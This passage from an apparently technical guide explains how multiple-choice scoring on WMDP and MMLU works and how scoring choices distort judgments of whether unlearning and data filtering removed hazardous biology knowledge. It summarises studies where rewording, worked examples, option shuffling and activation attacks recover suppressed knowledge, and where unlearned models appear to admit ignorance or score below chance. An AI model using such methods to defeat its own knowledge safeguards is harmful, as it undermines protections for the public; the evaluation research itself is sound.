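Spaces can also affect the score, because most models have separate tokens for "B" at the start of a line and "B" after a space. If the list uses one of these tokens and the harness looks up the other, it reads the probability of a token that the prompt doesn't make especially likely. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list, as in the prompt above, so that the listed letter and the expected answer are the same token. Some models also need a special marker at the start of the text.

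### From token probabilities to a score

For an option with several tokens, the harness multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. These products quickly become very small, so it adds logarithms instead. The result is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text after a prompt. If option $a_i$ has the tokens $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,m_i}$ and $x$ is the prompt, then

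$$\ell_i = \log P(a_i \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,j-1}).$$

Suppose the model gives "carbon" a probability of 0.010 after the yeast question, and then gives "dioxide" a probability of 0.67 after "carbon". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −4.6 and −0.4, which add up to a log-likelihood of −5.0 for "carbon dioxide". Log-likelihoods are never positive, and values closer to zero mean more probable text.

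To score an option, the harness joins the prompt and the option into one text and runs the model over it once, without generating anything. The model computes next-token probabilities at every position, and the harness looks up the probability of each token in the option. Scoring four answer texts takes up to four runs, but scoring letters takes only one, because a single set of next-token probabilities contains all four letters.

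The option with the highest $\ell_i$, or with the highest adjusted value if the harness corrects for length or wording, counts as the model's answer $\hat{\imath}$. Accuracy is the share of questions on which this is the correct option $i^*$:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{\imath}_n = i^*_n\big].$$

Scores on a test with several subjects can be averaged over questions or over subjects. If a model gets 80% on a subject with 900 questions and 40% on another with 100, its average is 76% over questions but 60% over subjects. For MMLU, Biderman and colleagues consider the average over questions correct because the test's official program computes it that way, and they write that the choice can change the result by several points. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues average over subjects to reflect the range of fields and find that the choice usually makes little difference.

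Either average can hide damage to a single subject. RMU lowered Zephyr's virology score by 26.5 points, but because MMLU has 57 subjects, that drop lowers the average over subjects by less than half a point.

### Correcting for length and wording

Letters are all equally long, but answer texts aren't. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long options tend to have low log-likelihoods even when they are correct. Harnesses therefore offer several ways to adjust $\ell_i$ before they compare the options:

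$$s_i^{\text{none}} = \ell_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_i}{\text{length of } a_i}, \qquad s_i^{\text{PMI}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i).$$

Here $P(a_i)$ is the probability of the option's text without the question. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another.

The three rules can give three different answers to the same question. Suppose the model produces these numbers for the yeast question under answer-text scoring:

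| Option | Log-likelihood | Characters | Log-probability without the question | Log-likelihood per character | Log-likelihood minus log-probability without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | **−4.0** | 6 | −6.0 | −0.67 | 2.0 |
| carbon dioxide | −5.0 | 14 | −10.0 | −0.36 | **5.0** |
| nitrogen gas | −7.2 | 12 | −11.0 | −0.60 | 3.8 |
| tiny grains of undissolved starch | −10.5 | 33 | −14.0 | **−0.32** | 3.5 |

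The option with the highest raw log-likelihood is "oxygen", a short and common word. Dividing each log-likelihood by the option's length selects "tiny grains of undissolved starch". Only subtracting the log-probability each option has without the question selects the correct answer, "carbon dioxide". The model's probabilities are the same in all three cases, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the model is marked correct.

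Dividing by length favours the starch option because much of a long phrase is easy to predict from its beginning. After "tiny grains of", only one or two of the remaining tokens are hard to predict, and the predictable ones raise the average log-likelihood per token.

The length can be in tokens, characters or bytes. Models differ in how they split text into tokens, so with token length, two models could get different adjustments for the same option. Biderman and colleagues use bytes in their harness. In plain English, each character takes one byte, but Greek letters, which are common in protein names, take two.

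Subtraction addresses a different problem, which Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer, but the test lists only one of them. In the yeast example, "carbon dioxide" loses probability to "CO2", "a gas" and "bubbles", none of which is an option. In an example from the paper, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous country in North America and assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" as the option, "Canada" becomes the more probable answer, even though the model's knowledge of geography hasn't changed.

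The justification for subtracting comes from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(a_i \mid q)}{P(a_i)} = \frac{P(q \mid a_i)}{P(q)}.$$

Since $P(q)$ is the same for all four options, ranking them by the left-hand side ranks them by how probable each would make the question. The difference of 5.0 for "carbon dioxide" means the question makes this text about 148 times more likely ($e^{5.0}$), while it makes "oxygen" only about 7 times more likely.

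$P(a_i)$ is hard to estimate reliably because models aren't trained to estimate the probability of a phrase without context. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates varied wildly, so they instead measured the probability of each option after a short phrase that fits the task, such as "the answer is:". This worked better than the raw and length-adjusted scores on most of their datasets.

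Gu, Tafjord and colleagues choose how to adjust log-likelihoods separately for each test, largely based on which method gave 15 base models the highest accuracy. For five of their ten tests, including MMLU when they score it by answer text, they divide each answer's log-likelihood by its number of characters. Where the options contain unusual wording, they subtract the answer's log-likelihood without the question. They make no adjustment where the answers are "yes" and "no". They also score by both letter and answer text, and report the higher result.

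Taking the higher score is sensible for tests of suppression, because the danger is overlooking knowledge that remains. It also raises the chance level slightly. If a model guesses at random on 1,273 questions, independently under each rule, the higher of its two scores will average about 25.7%.

### What forcing a choice leaves out

In letter scoring, the harness compares the probabilities of only four tokens, A to D, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Suppose a model with refusal training is given the yeast question and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", as the next token. It assigns A to D probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, and other tokens share the rest. A user would almost certainly see a refusal, but the harness marks the model correct because B, the right answer, is the most probable of the four letters.

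The refusal has no effect on the result because of how the model computes probabilities. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary $V$ it first produces a raw score, the logit $z_t$, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})} = e^{z_{\text{B}} - z_{\text{A}}}.$$

The logit of "I" appears in the denominator of every probability and cancels out when the harness compares two letters. Before refusal training, the same model might have given A to D probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. In that case, refusal training divided all four by ten without changing their order. This explains why Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when scored by letter on the WMDP questions it tended to refuse.

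A harness can also compare all tokens in the vocabulary, as in the exact-match test that Biderman and colleagues describe. The test takes the most probable token at each step and checks whether the result is the target text. In the refusal example this test fails, because the most probable token is "I". Another check is to add up the probabilities of the four letters, which total 0.90 before refusal training and 0.09 after it. When the sum is small, the harness is ranking continuations that the model would hardly ever produce, and the letter score describes the model's behaviour poorly.

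Refusals can't affect forced-choice scores. This makes the method preferable for testing whether a model has hazardous knowledge, but unsuitable for testing what a user would see.

### Accuracy and the probability of the correct option

Accuracy records which option scored highest, but not by how much. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget baking and checks the yeast question, whose correct answer is B, at three points during training. For simplicity, the four answer letters share all the probability.

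| Point in training | A | B | C | D | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Right |
| Partway through | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.22 | Right |
| Slightly later | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 | Wrong |

If all the questions behaved like this one, accuracy would stay at 100% while the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.40, then drop to 0% when it fell by another 0.02. On a real test, accuracy drops more gradually because the correct answer loses its lead at different points on different questions. Even so, accuracy can change only modestly when the model loses much of its confidence in the correct answers, and it can change a lot when probabilities shift slightly among options that were nearly tied.

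Qian and colleagues define two alternatives to accuracy. Answer probability is $e^{s_{i^*}}$, the probability of the correct option on its own. Conditional probability is the correct option's share of the total for all the listed options:

$$\frac{e^{s_{i^*}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

In the answer-text example, "carbon dioxide" has a conditional probability of 0.26 and "oxygen" has one of 0.71. These are the model's true probabilities only if the harness hasn't adjusted the log-likelihoods.

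In the refusal example, the answer probability of B fell from 0.50 to 0.05, but its conditional probability stayed at 0.56. A fall in answer probability alone suggests that the model has become less willing to answer in the expected form, while a fall in both suggests that it has become worse at telling the correct option from the others.

Qian and colleagues compared setups that differed only in whether they measured answer probability or accuracy. Answer probability did better in 93% of the comparisons on the 2-billion-parameter models, and accuracy in 6%. On the larger models, the split was 63% to 37%. These experiments tracked models as they gained knowledge. The same reasoning should apply to models that lose it, but the experiments didn't test that.

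Researchers mostly report accuracy rather than answer probabilities, perhaps because accuracy is easier to explain and to compare with earlier work. Publishing the probabilities as well would take little effort, since the harness already computes them.

### Reading a score near 25%

For four-option questions, the guessing correction $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$ converts a score $s$ into the share of questions that a model knows, assuming it guesses blindly on the rest. A score of 25% becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. For other numbers of options, the chance level $b$ replaces 0.25 and $1 - b$ replaces 0.75. The mathematics test by Raimondi and colleagues has three options per question, so a score of about 33% is chance level there, as 25% is on WMDP.

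The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer to a question or knows nothing about it. A model with partial knowledge, which can always rule out two of the four options but never decide between the other two, scores 50%. The formula then gives $k = 0.33$, although the model doesn't know any answer outright. The corrected figure is therefore better read as a rescaled score than as a count of known facts.

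Chance also produces some scatter around 25%. The standard error measures its typical size:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

At a score of 25%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points for the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio and 2.1 points for the 408 chemistry questions. About 95% of blind guessers on WMDP-Bio would score within two standard errors of 25%, or between 22.6% and 27.4%.

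A model can score inside the range and still know some of the answers. If it knows 40 of the 1,273 answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is 27.4%, right at the upper limit, so it has about an even chance of looking like a blind guesser. In chemistry, the same is true of a model that knows about 23 of the 408 answers. This would hardly matter for most subjects, but a developer worried about a few especially dangerous facts can't use an average over many questions to rule out that the model knows them.

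Biderman and colleagues, whose harness reports the standard error by default, explain that it estimates how much the score would change with a new sample of questions from a larger collection of similar ones. It doesn't include the effect of a different prompt or scoring rule. It also treats the questions as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if several come from the same scientific paper, because a model may get all of them right or all of them wrong.

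Repeating the same test on the same model adds almost no information, because forced choice involves no random sampling. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues note that the type of graphics processor, or the number of questions processed together, can still change the rounding enough to reverse a choice between nearly equal options. Such near-ties should be most common in a model that spreads its probability evenly, as successful suppression is supposed to make it do. But the reversals go in both directions, so the average score should barely change.

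### Models that always choose the same letter

A model can score exactly 25% without guessing if it always picks the same letter. Its score is then the share of questions for which that letter is correct. Model K always answered A and got 25 of 100 baking questions right. If A had been correct for 31 questions, Model K would have scored 31%, and someone might have mistaken the extra six points for surviving knowledge.

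Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a bias of this kind in real unlearned models. For *Unlearners Can Lie*, they applied nine unlearning methods to two open models and tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio questions with an added fifth option, E, "I don't know". Several of the methods use gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the texts in the forget corpus. Models trained this way chose E very often, so they appeared to recognise their own ignorance.

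But the models chose the "I don't know" option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with an irrelevant remark about the weather. The researchers then moved the added option to a random position among the five. A model unlearned with NPO, one of the gradient-ascent methods, chose "I don't know" on 19.24% of the questions and the irrelevant remark on 17.65%. Both figures are close to the 20% expected if the text had no effect on the choice, so the earlier preference for "I don't know" was for the option's position or letter.

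Gu, Du and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. A model that divides its probability evenly among four letters has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and a model that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of 0. The gradient-ascent models had very low entropy, and their highest logits often belonged to rare or irrelevant tokens. A harness that ranks only the letters A to D would give such a model an ordinary-looking score, even though its most likely next token was not one of those letters.

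A model biased towards one letter can still have the knowledge. Suppose Model K always gives A a probability of 0.90 and, whenever a different letter is correct, gives that letter 0.07 and the other two less. Its accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing, and the average probability it gives the correct letter is only about 28%. But the correct letter comes second on each of the 75 questions where A is wrong. If the evaluator ignores A on these questions and takes the most probable of the other three letters, Model K gets all 75 right, while Model N, which never learned about baking, gets about 25.

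Evaluators can detect a bias toward particular answer letters by counting how often the model chose each one. On 1,273 four-choice questions, a model without a preference would choose each letter about 318 times. If the harness saved the result for every question, this check doesn't require another run.

### Scores below chance

A score far below chance can show that a model is able to distinguish the correct answers but systematically selects others. On WMDP-Bio, a score of 15% would be about eight standard errors below the 25% expected by chance.

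A below-chance score can have more innocent explanations, which an evaluator should rule out first. A model that always picks C will score 18% if C is correct on 18% of the questions. A mistake in the answer key, or a program that reads the options in the wrong order, can also push a knowledgeable model's score below chance.

With answer-text scoring, 25% is not a reliable baseline for four-option questions, because wording alone can favour the wrong options. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-3 pick the most probable option without seeing the question. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, four sizes of the model scored between 10.0% and 11.4%. With the question in the prompt, the smallest model still scored only 17.2%, but subtracting each option's log-probability without the question raised this to 42.8%. The raw score was low because the correct answers tended to have less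 probable wording than the wrong ones, and there was no reason to suspect the model of concealing knowledge of school science.

Some harness settings also hide scores below chance. One rescaling rule that Qian and colleagues compare applies the guessing correction and then replaces negative results with 0. This is harmless when averaging many tests of general ability, but in a test of suppression it would give a model that avoids the correct answers the same score as one that never learned them.

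## Experiments that change the questions

If a model's weights stay the same and its score changes, the cause must lie in the test. Researchers therefore hide the question, hide or shuffle the options, or reword the text, then score the same model again to find out how much of its WMDP score reflects knowledge of biology. *Deep Ignorance* includes some of the most thorough of these experiments, because O'Brien and colleagues had to find out whether their filtered models actually lacked the knowledge.

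### Hiding the question

Models that see four answer options but no question usually score above the 25% expected from guessing. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) ran this options-only test on several multiple-choice benchmarks, and in 11 of 12 cases the models significantly beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Larger models tended to score higher. The paper recommends publishing the options-only score next to the ordinary one.

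O'Brien and colleagues gave three models much larger than their own the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorised test questions can't be the main reason for these scores, because Llama 3.3 scored highest and its reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP's public release.

One cue is length, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, perhaps because it measured length or broke ties differently. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are another cue, since they are usually correct on WMDP-Bio. Google's small model gemma-2b-it tended to choose them whatever the other options were. It chose "All of the above" even when that was the first option.

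Random guessing scores 25%, but a model that lacks the knowledge and is good at taking tests should do considerably better. Always choosing the longest option requires no biology, yet the guessing correction would count it as knowing 28% of the answers. Zephyr scored 31.2% after RMU, well below the score from that rule. Either Zephyr was never good at using such cues, or RMU disrupted other abilities as well as its knowledge.

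### Scores without the guessable questions

O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that all three large models answered correctly from the options alone. This removed 405 questions, or 31.81% of the test, and left 868. If the models' successes had been unrelated, only about 179 questions would have met this condition, so the models were probably responding to the same features.

The rule misses some shortcuts. A question stays in the test if at least one of the three models got it wrong. The published scores imply that, on the remaining 868 questions, Llama 3.3 still got about 33.5% right from the options alone, compared with 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. Three models guessing at random would each get about 24% on questions selected this way. The rule also can't catch a cue that works only when the question is visible, such as an option that repeats an unusual word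 from the question.

It also discards some questions that do test knowledge. Suppose a question in a baking test has the options "yeast makes gas, which expands the dough", "yeast turns flour into salt", "yeast cools the dough until it sets" and "yeast draws the water out of the dough". Anyone who knows what yeast does can pick the first without seeing the question, because the other three are false.

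The table shows the models' scores on each group of questions, with scores corrected for guessing in brackets. Both filters used the keyword list throughout the main stage of pretraining. In a shorter final stage, the strong filter again removed everything the list flagged, while the weak filter used a second classifier to keep some of the flagged documents.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
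|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% (37%) | 73.33% (64%) | 43.20% (24%) |
| Strong filter | 39.91% (20%) | 49.14% (32%) | 34.68% (13%) |
| Weak filter | 41.16% (22%) | 56.79% (42%) | 33.87% (12%) |

After the correction, the unfiltered model seems to know 37% of the answers on the whole test but only 24% on the questions left after removing the guessable ones. If it also really knows 24% of the guessable ones, shortcuts account for about a third of its apparent knowledge on the whole test.

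That estimate is probably too high. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the guessable questions by 24 points and the weak filter by 17, while each lowered accuracy on the rest by only about 9. Removing biology papers shouldn't stop a model from noticing that one option is longer than the others, so much of the unfiltered model's success on the "guessable" questions must have depended on knowledge of biology, either alone or in combination with the cues.

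Shortcuts make all three models look more knowledgeable than they are, but they barely change the apparent effect of the strong filter, which cuts the corrected score by 46% on the full test and by 47% on the 868 remaining questions. The strong filter looks better than the weak one on the full test and worse on the 868 questions, but by less than a point, and the standard error on those questions is about 1.6 points. O'Brien and colleagues also report a second score for the strong filter on the same questions, 35.37%, elsewhere in the paper, so a gap this small is not meaningful.

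O'Brien and colleagues also scored six popular open models of similar size from other developers, and all lost about 8 to 10 percentage points without the guessable questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, fell from 72.43% to 64.63%.

Shortcuts can also make suppressed knowledge seem to return. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined WMDP cybersecurity questions after an attack on a suppressed model. The longest option was correct on 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy had gone up (52%) and on 1 of the other 7 (14%). With so few questions, this is only a hint, but it's a reason to repeat such experiments on questions that can't be answered with shortcuts.

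### Hiding the options

O'Brien and colleagues also used answer-text scoring, which hides the options from the model, and adjusted the likelihoods for length.

Some questions make no sense without their answer options. "What gas makes dough rise?" works without a list, but "Which of the following flours has the most protein?" doesn't, because the answer depends on which flours are listed. O'Brien and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model classify each WMDP-Bio question. They told it to reject a question if it refers to the options, if its options refer to each other, or if its options merely complete the question's sentence. They dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

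The new format changes how ordinary models compare. On the 868 letter-scored questions, Gemma-3 4B scores 52.42%, against 43.20% for the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. On the answer-text questions, the two are nearly equal, at 36.15% and 36.34%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops 18 points from the first test to the second, compared with 7 for the unfiltered model.

Changing the questions also changes how suppression methods compare. The figures below come from the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which the research group EleutherAI released with the paper. One version of circuit breaking adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

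| Model | Letter scoring, 868 questions | Answer-text scoring, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% |

Circuit breaking beats the strong filter by about 6 points under letter scoring but trails it by almost 5 under answer-text scoring. Each gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The reversal disappears when adversarial training is added to circuit breaking, which then ties with the strong filter under answer-text scoring and is still well ahead under letter scoring.

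### Why the ranking depends on the format

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its test-taking skills. If a filtered model can see the answer options, it can use general biology to reject an implausible one, or simply pick the most detailed. Hiding the options leaves it with far fewer clues to the answer.

Two of O'Brien and colleagues' other results support this explanation. In one experiment, they searched for disturbances to a model's internal activity that would make it answer correctly. These attacks were surprisingly effective on the filtered models under letter scoring but not under answer-text scoring, and the researchers speculate that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions. In the other, they added deliberately false biology documents to the training of filtered models, expecting scores to fall. Scores often rose. False documents shouldn't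 teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the test. (Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.)

Circuit breaking instead scrambles the model's internal activity when it encounters the target subject. A letter-scored prompt contains the question and four technical options, all of which can trigger the scrambling before the model reaches the answer letter, the only token scored. An answer-text prompt contains less technical text. If that is why the scores differ, a circuit-broken model's low letter score reflects a failure to process the question and doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

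The best evidence for this comes from an open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with instructions to avoid making the correct answer the longest. They then included the relevant abstract in the prompt with each question. The unfiltered and filtered models did well, but models with circuit breaking struggled even though the prompt contained the answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain their failure.

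But the two columns of the table also use different questions. The 868 exclude those that three models could guess, and the 1,076 exclude those that need a list of answer choices. This difference could explain some of the reversal. A fair comparison would score every model in both formats on the questions the two sets share, and there must be at least 671 of these. O'Brien and colleagues have published both sets, so anyone with the models could run it.

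A model without the relevant knowledge wouldn't necessarily score 25% on the answer-text version either, because the length and wording of the options affect the result. Scoring the same answers without the question would help show whether the strong filter's 24.44% is pure guessing.

### Practice with the multiple-choice format

Filtering might have lowered scores by removing exam-style documents. The filtered models could then retain the biological knowledge but have had little training in answering with a letter.

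O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the weakly filtered model scored lower because it lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained it and the unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after removing any that contained terms on their keyword list. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the filtered model's lower score.

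The small gain is unsurprising, since both models had already been trained on billions of tokens of instruction data, including many multiple-choice questions. MMLU scores fell by 2 to 3 points after the extra practice. The experiment doesn't test the concern about circuit breaking, which is that suppression itself disrupts the choice of a letter. A developer could check for this by giving a circuit-broken model letter-scored questions on harmless subjects that use similar technical vocabulary.

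### Reordering and adding options

Changing the order of the options separates a preference for a letter from a preference for an answer. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that always picks A will be right in 6 of them, whatever the question.

Reordering can also reveal knowledge that a strong letter preference hides. Model K, for example, gives A a probability of 0.90 and, when another letter is correct, gives that letter 0.07. Averaged over all 24 orders, the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.28 and each wrong answer about 0.24, because every option appears in position A equally often. Picking the option with the highest average would raise Model K's score from 25% to 100%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a correction called PriDe that needs less computation. It estimates the letter preference by reordering a small number of questions and removes that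 preference from the rest.

A stable answer isn't always a sign of knowledge, though. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tested gemma-2b-it, before any suppression, on WMDP-Bio with the answer options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 172 questions right in every order. With the question hidden, it still got 39 of those (23%) right in every order and 72 (42%) right in at least 20, so many of its most reliable answers didn't depend on the question.

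Most research on option order concerns ordinary models. *Bits or permutations?* reports that, across 41 models or training checkpoints and 12 benchmarks, the share of questions on which reordering the options changes a model's choice is related to the model's accuracy and uncertainty. Suppression usually lowers accuracy and may raise uncertainty, so order could matter more after suppression. But this is an extrapolation, and *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) cautions that such associations don't establish causes. It also notes that a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

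Published scores usually come from a single ordering of the answer options, which may inflate them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, *ABCD* (2026) found that many models did best with the options in their original order and scored substantially lower after even minor changes. The paper attributes this to reliance on answer positions. Exposure to the published test during training could produce the same pattern.

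Researchers can also add an answer option. *Leak@k* (2025) gave WMDP-Bio questions a fifth choice, an apology for not knowing the answer, and compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the text of each option. The original model chose the apology on 12.4% of questions. It did so on 62.5% after unlearning with RMU and on 94.2% after unlearning with NPO. The paper concludes that NPO effectively removes the target knowledge, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Training could make a stock apology the most likely text just by making technical answers less likely. A control like the remark about the weather used by Gu, Du and colleagues would test for this.

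### Rewording and worked examples

Suppression might also depend on how a question is phrased. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied RMU and the older method LLMU to two instruction-tuned models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They asked the WMDP questions in about 40 altered forms. Some reworded or translated the question, and others put five solved questions on an unrelated subject before it. Translating the question and adding solved questions generally had the largest effect.

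Doshi and Stickland's main result is that such changes can multiply accuracy more than tenfold. This depends heavily on the scoring rule. They let the models write their answers and counted a missing answer as wrong, so a model could score far below the 25% expected from guessing by producing nonsense. The RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released scored 14.6% on written answers, although Li and colleagues had measured 31.2% by forced choice.

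The next table shows how often each model answered WMDP-Bio questions and how often those answers were correct. It compares the original wording with the altered form that gave the highest overall score. The share answered can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Share of questions answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU | 14.6% → 29.3% | 37% → 91% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
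| Llama, RMU | 10.8% → 21.3% | 36% → 70% | 29.6% → 30.4% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | 18.5% → 25.4% | 27% → 76% | 68.9% → 33.3% |
| Llama, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59.4% → 48.6% |

In three of the four cases, the models mostly answered more often. If Zephyr with RMU had kept its original correct answers and guessed blindly on the extra questions it now attempted, it would have scored about 28%, close to its actual 29.3%. The same calculation gives 19% for Llama with RMU, which scored 21.3%. Doshi and Stickland chose the best of about 40 results, which could account for differences of this size. For Zephyr with LLMU, the calculation gives a higher score than the model achieved.

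Llama with LLMU is the exception, reaching 37.4% when guessing would have brought it to about 21%. This score isn't conclusive, because the longest-option rule alone gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. Another experiment by Doshi and Stickland is stronger evidence that LLMU left knowledge in place. They used LLMU to suppress biology in general and tested the resulting models on MMLU's biology subjects. After five solved chemistry questions, the Llama model answered about 62% of the test and got 64.3% of those answers right, close to the original model's 69.6%.

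RMU seems to affect questions unevenly. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) scored an RMU model on WMDP-Bio by forced choice and found 30.24% accuracy. Accuracy was 38.94% on questions where the model's most probable next token was one of the four answer letters, and 25.16% on the rest, about what guessing would give. An overall score of 30% can therefore average questions on which suppression has reduced the model to guessing with questions on which it still does noticeably better.

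O'Brien and colleagues also tested their own models with 16 worked examples kept out of the test set. Filtering resisted the examples better than no safeguard but less well than circuit breaking, and combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models robust to them.

Two suppressed models with nearly the same score on the standard prompt can react very differently when the prompt is changed. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports that RMU and another method, simNPO, brought Llama-3-8B to 25% and 26% on WMDP-Bio. Under the most effective of a range of altered prompts, the scores were 28% for RMU and 60% for simNPO.

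RMU resisted the altered prompts much better than the other method, but it also removed nearly all of this Llama model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the surrounding field. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level questions on topics close to those in WMDP-Bio. The original Llama answered all of them correctly, while the RMU version scored 26%, about chance. No human expert checked the biology questions, but the drop is too large for a few bad questions to explain.

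## Comparing results across evaluation harnesses

The same model can get different WMDP scores in two papers even if neither contains a mistake. The questions don't specify many details of the test, such as the exact prompt and how to handle a reply that names no option, and these details vary between harnesses. If one paper reports 60% for an ordinary model and another reports 45% for a suppressed one, part of the 15-point gap may come from differences between the harnesses.

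### The steps between a question and a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a score as the output of a chain of five steps. For a benchmark $b$ and a model $m$, they write

$$S_b(m) = A_b\big(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b)))\big).$$

Here $D_b$ is the dataset of questions and official answers. $P_b$ turns each question into a prompt, $I_b$ runs the model on the prompt, $E_b$ finds the answer in the model's output and scores it, and $A_b$ averages the scores.

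A harness can fail to credit a correct answer. Suppose a model replies to a baking question with "A good dough rises because of yeast, so B", and B is right. A harness that reads the first capital letter from A to D as the answer will mark the reply wrong. A harness that stops the reply after five tokens will cut off the B. If a harness leaves questions without a usable answer out of the average, a model can score higher by answering fewer questions.

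Berriche and colleagues divide the evaluation process into nine settings, including the chat format, the length limit on replies and the treatment of invalid answers. Across eight cybersecurity benchmarks, that makes 72 settings, and the documentation alone wasn't enough to reproduce 44 of them. Anyone repeating a published test may therefore have to read its code or guess.

Letter scoring avoids several of these problems because the model generates no text, so length limits and extraction rules don't affect the score. The score still depends on the dataset, the prompt and how results are averaged.

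### How two harnesses run WMDP

Li and colleagues ran WMDP with version 0.4.2 of EleutherAI's widely used lm-evaluation-harness. The UK AI Security Institute offers WMDP in Inspect Evals, its collection of ready-made tests. In that version, the model has to write its answer, and the prompt shown on the *WMDP* page limits the reply to the word "ANSWER", a colon and a letter.

| | lm-evaluation-harness, as Li and colleagues used it | Inspect Evals |
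|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question and options, no solved examples | Instruction on the reply format, then question and options |
| The model's answer | The most probable of the four letters | The letter the model writes |
| Refusals and malformed replies | Cannot occur | Count as wrong if accuracy covers every question |
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Text output only |
| Random variation | Only from rounding | Possible if the user turns on random sampling |
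| Number of questions | 3,668 in the revised paper | 3,668 |

The two methods can give very different scores to a model that refuses. Suppose a model declines 60% of the biology questions and gets 70% of the others right. Inspect Evals would give it 28%, which is close to chance. If the model knows the answers to the refused questions equally well, letter scoring would give it about 70%. In practice the gap may be much smaller. Epifantsev and colleagues found that a model that often refused free-form questions nearly always named a letter when given options.

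Harnesses can also differ in whether they send the question inside a chat template or as plain text. The template adds special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations with these markers and may behave differently without them. Inspect Evals doesn't specify a template on its WMDP page. The provider of a hosted model normally adds one, but with a downloaded model the evaluator has to check that the template is applied.

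Naming the harness doesn't fully identify the test either. The current documentation for EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness describes an option to change a task's format when starting a run, for example from letter scoring to written answers. One of the formats on its *prompt formats* page has the model reason step by step before it answers. Two papers could therefore both report using this harness but have scored their models differently.

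Prompts differ even in small details. A copy of the harness's MMLU settings on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, puts each option letter at the start of a line, while Gu, Tafjord and colleagues put a space before it.

The program also changes over time. Version 0.4.12 appeared in May 2026, according to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) page, which also mentions a setting, added in July 2025, that removes a model's reasoning from its reply. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* requires contributors to raise a task's version number after any change that breaks compatibility with earlier results. That number covers the task's settings, so it may not change when someone replaces the questions at the source the harness downloads from, as happened with WMDP.

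### Two releases of the questions

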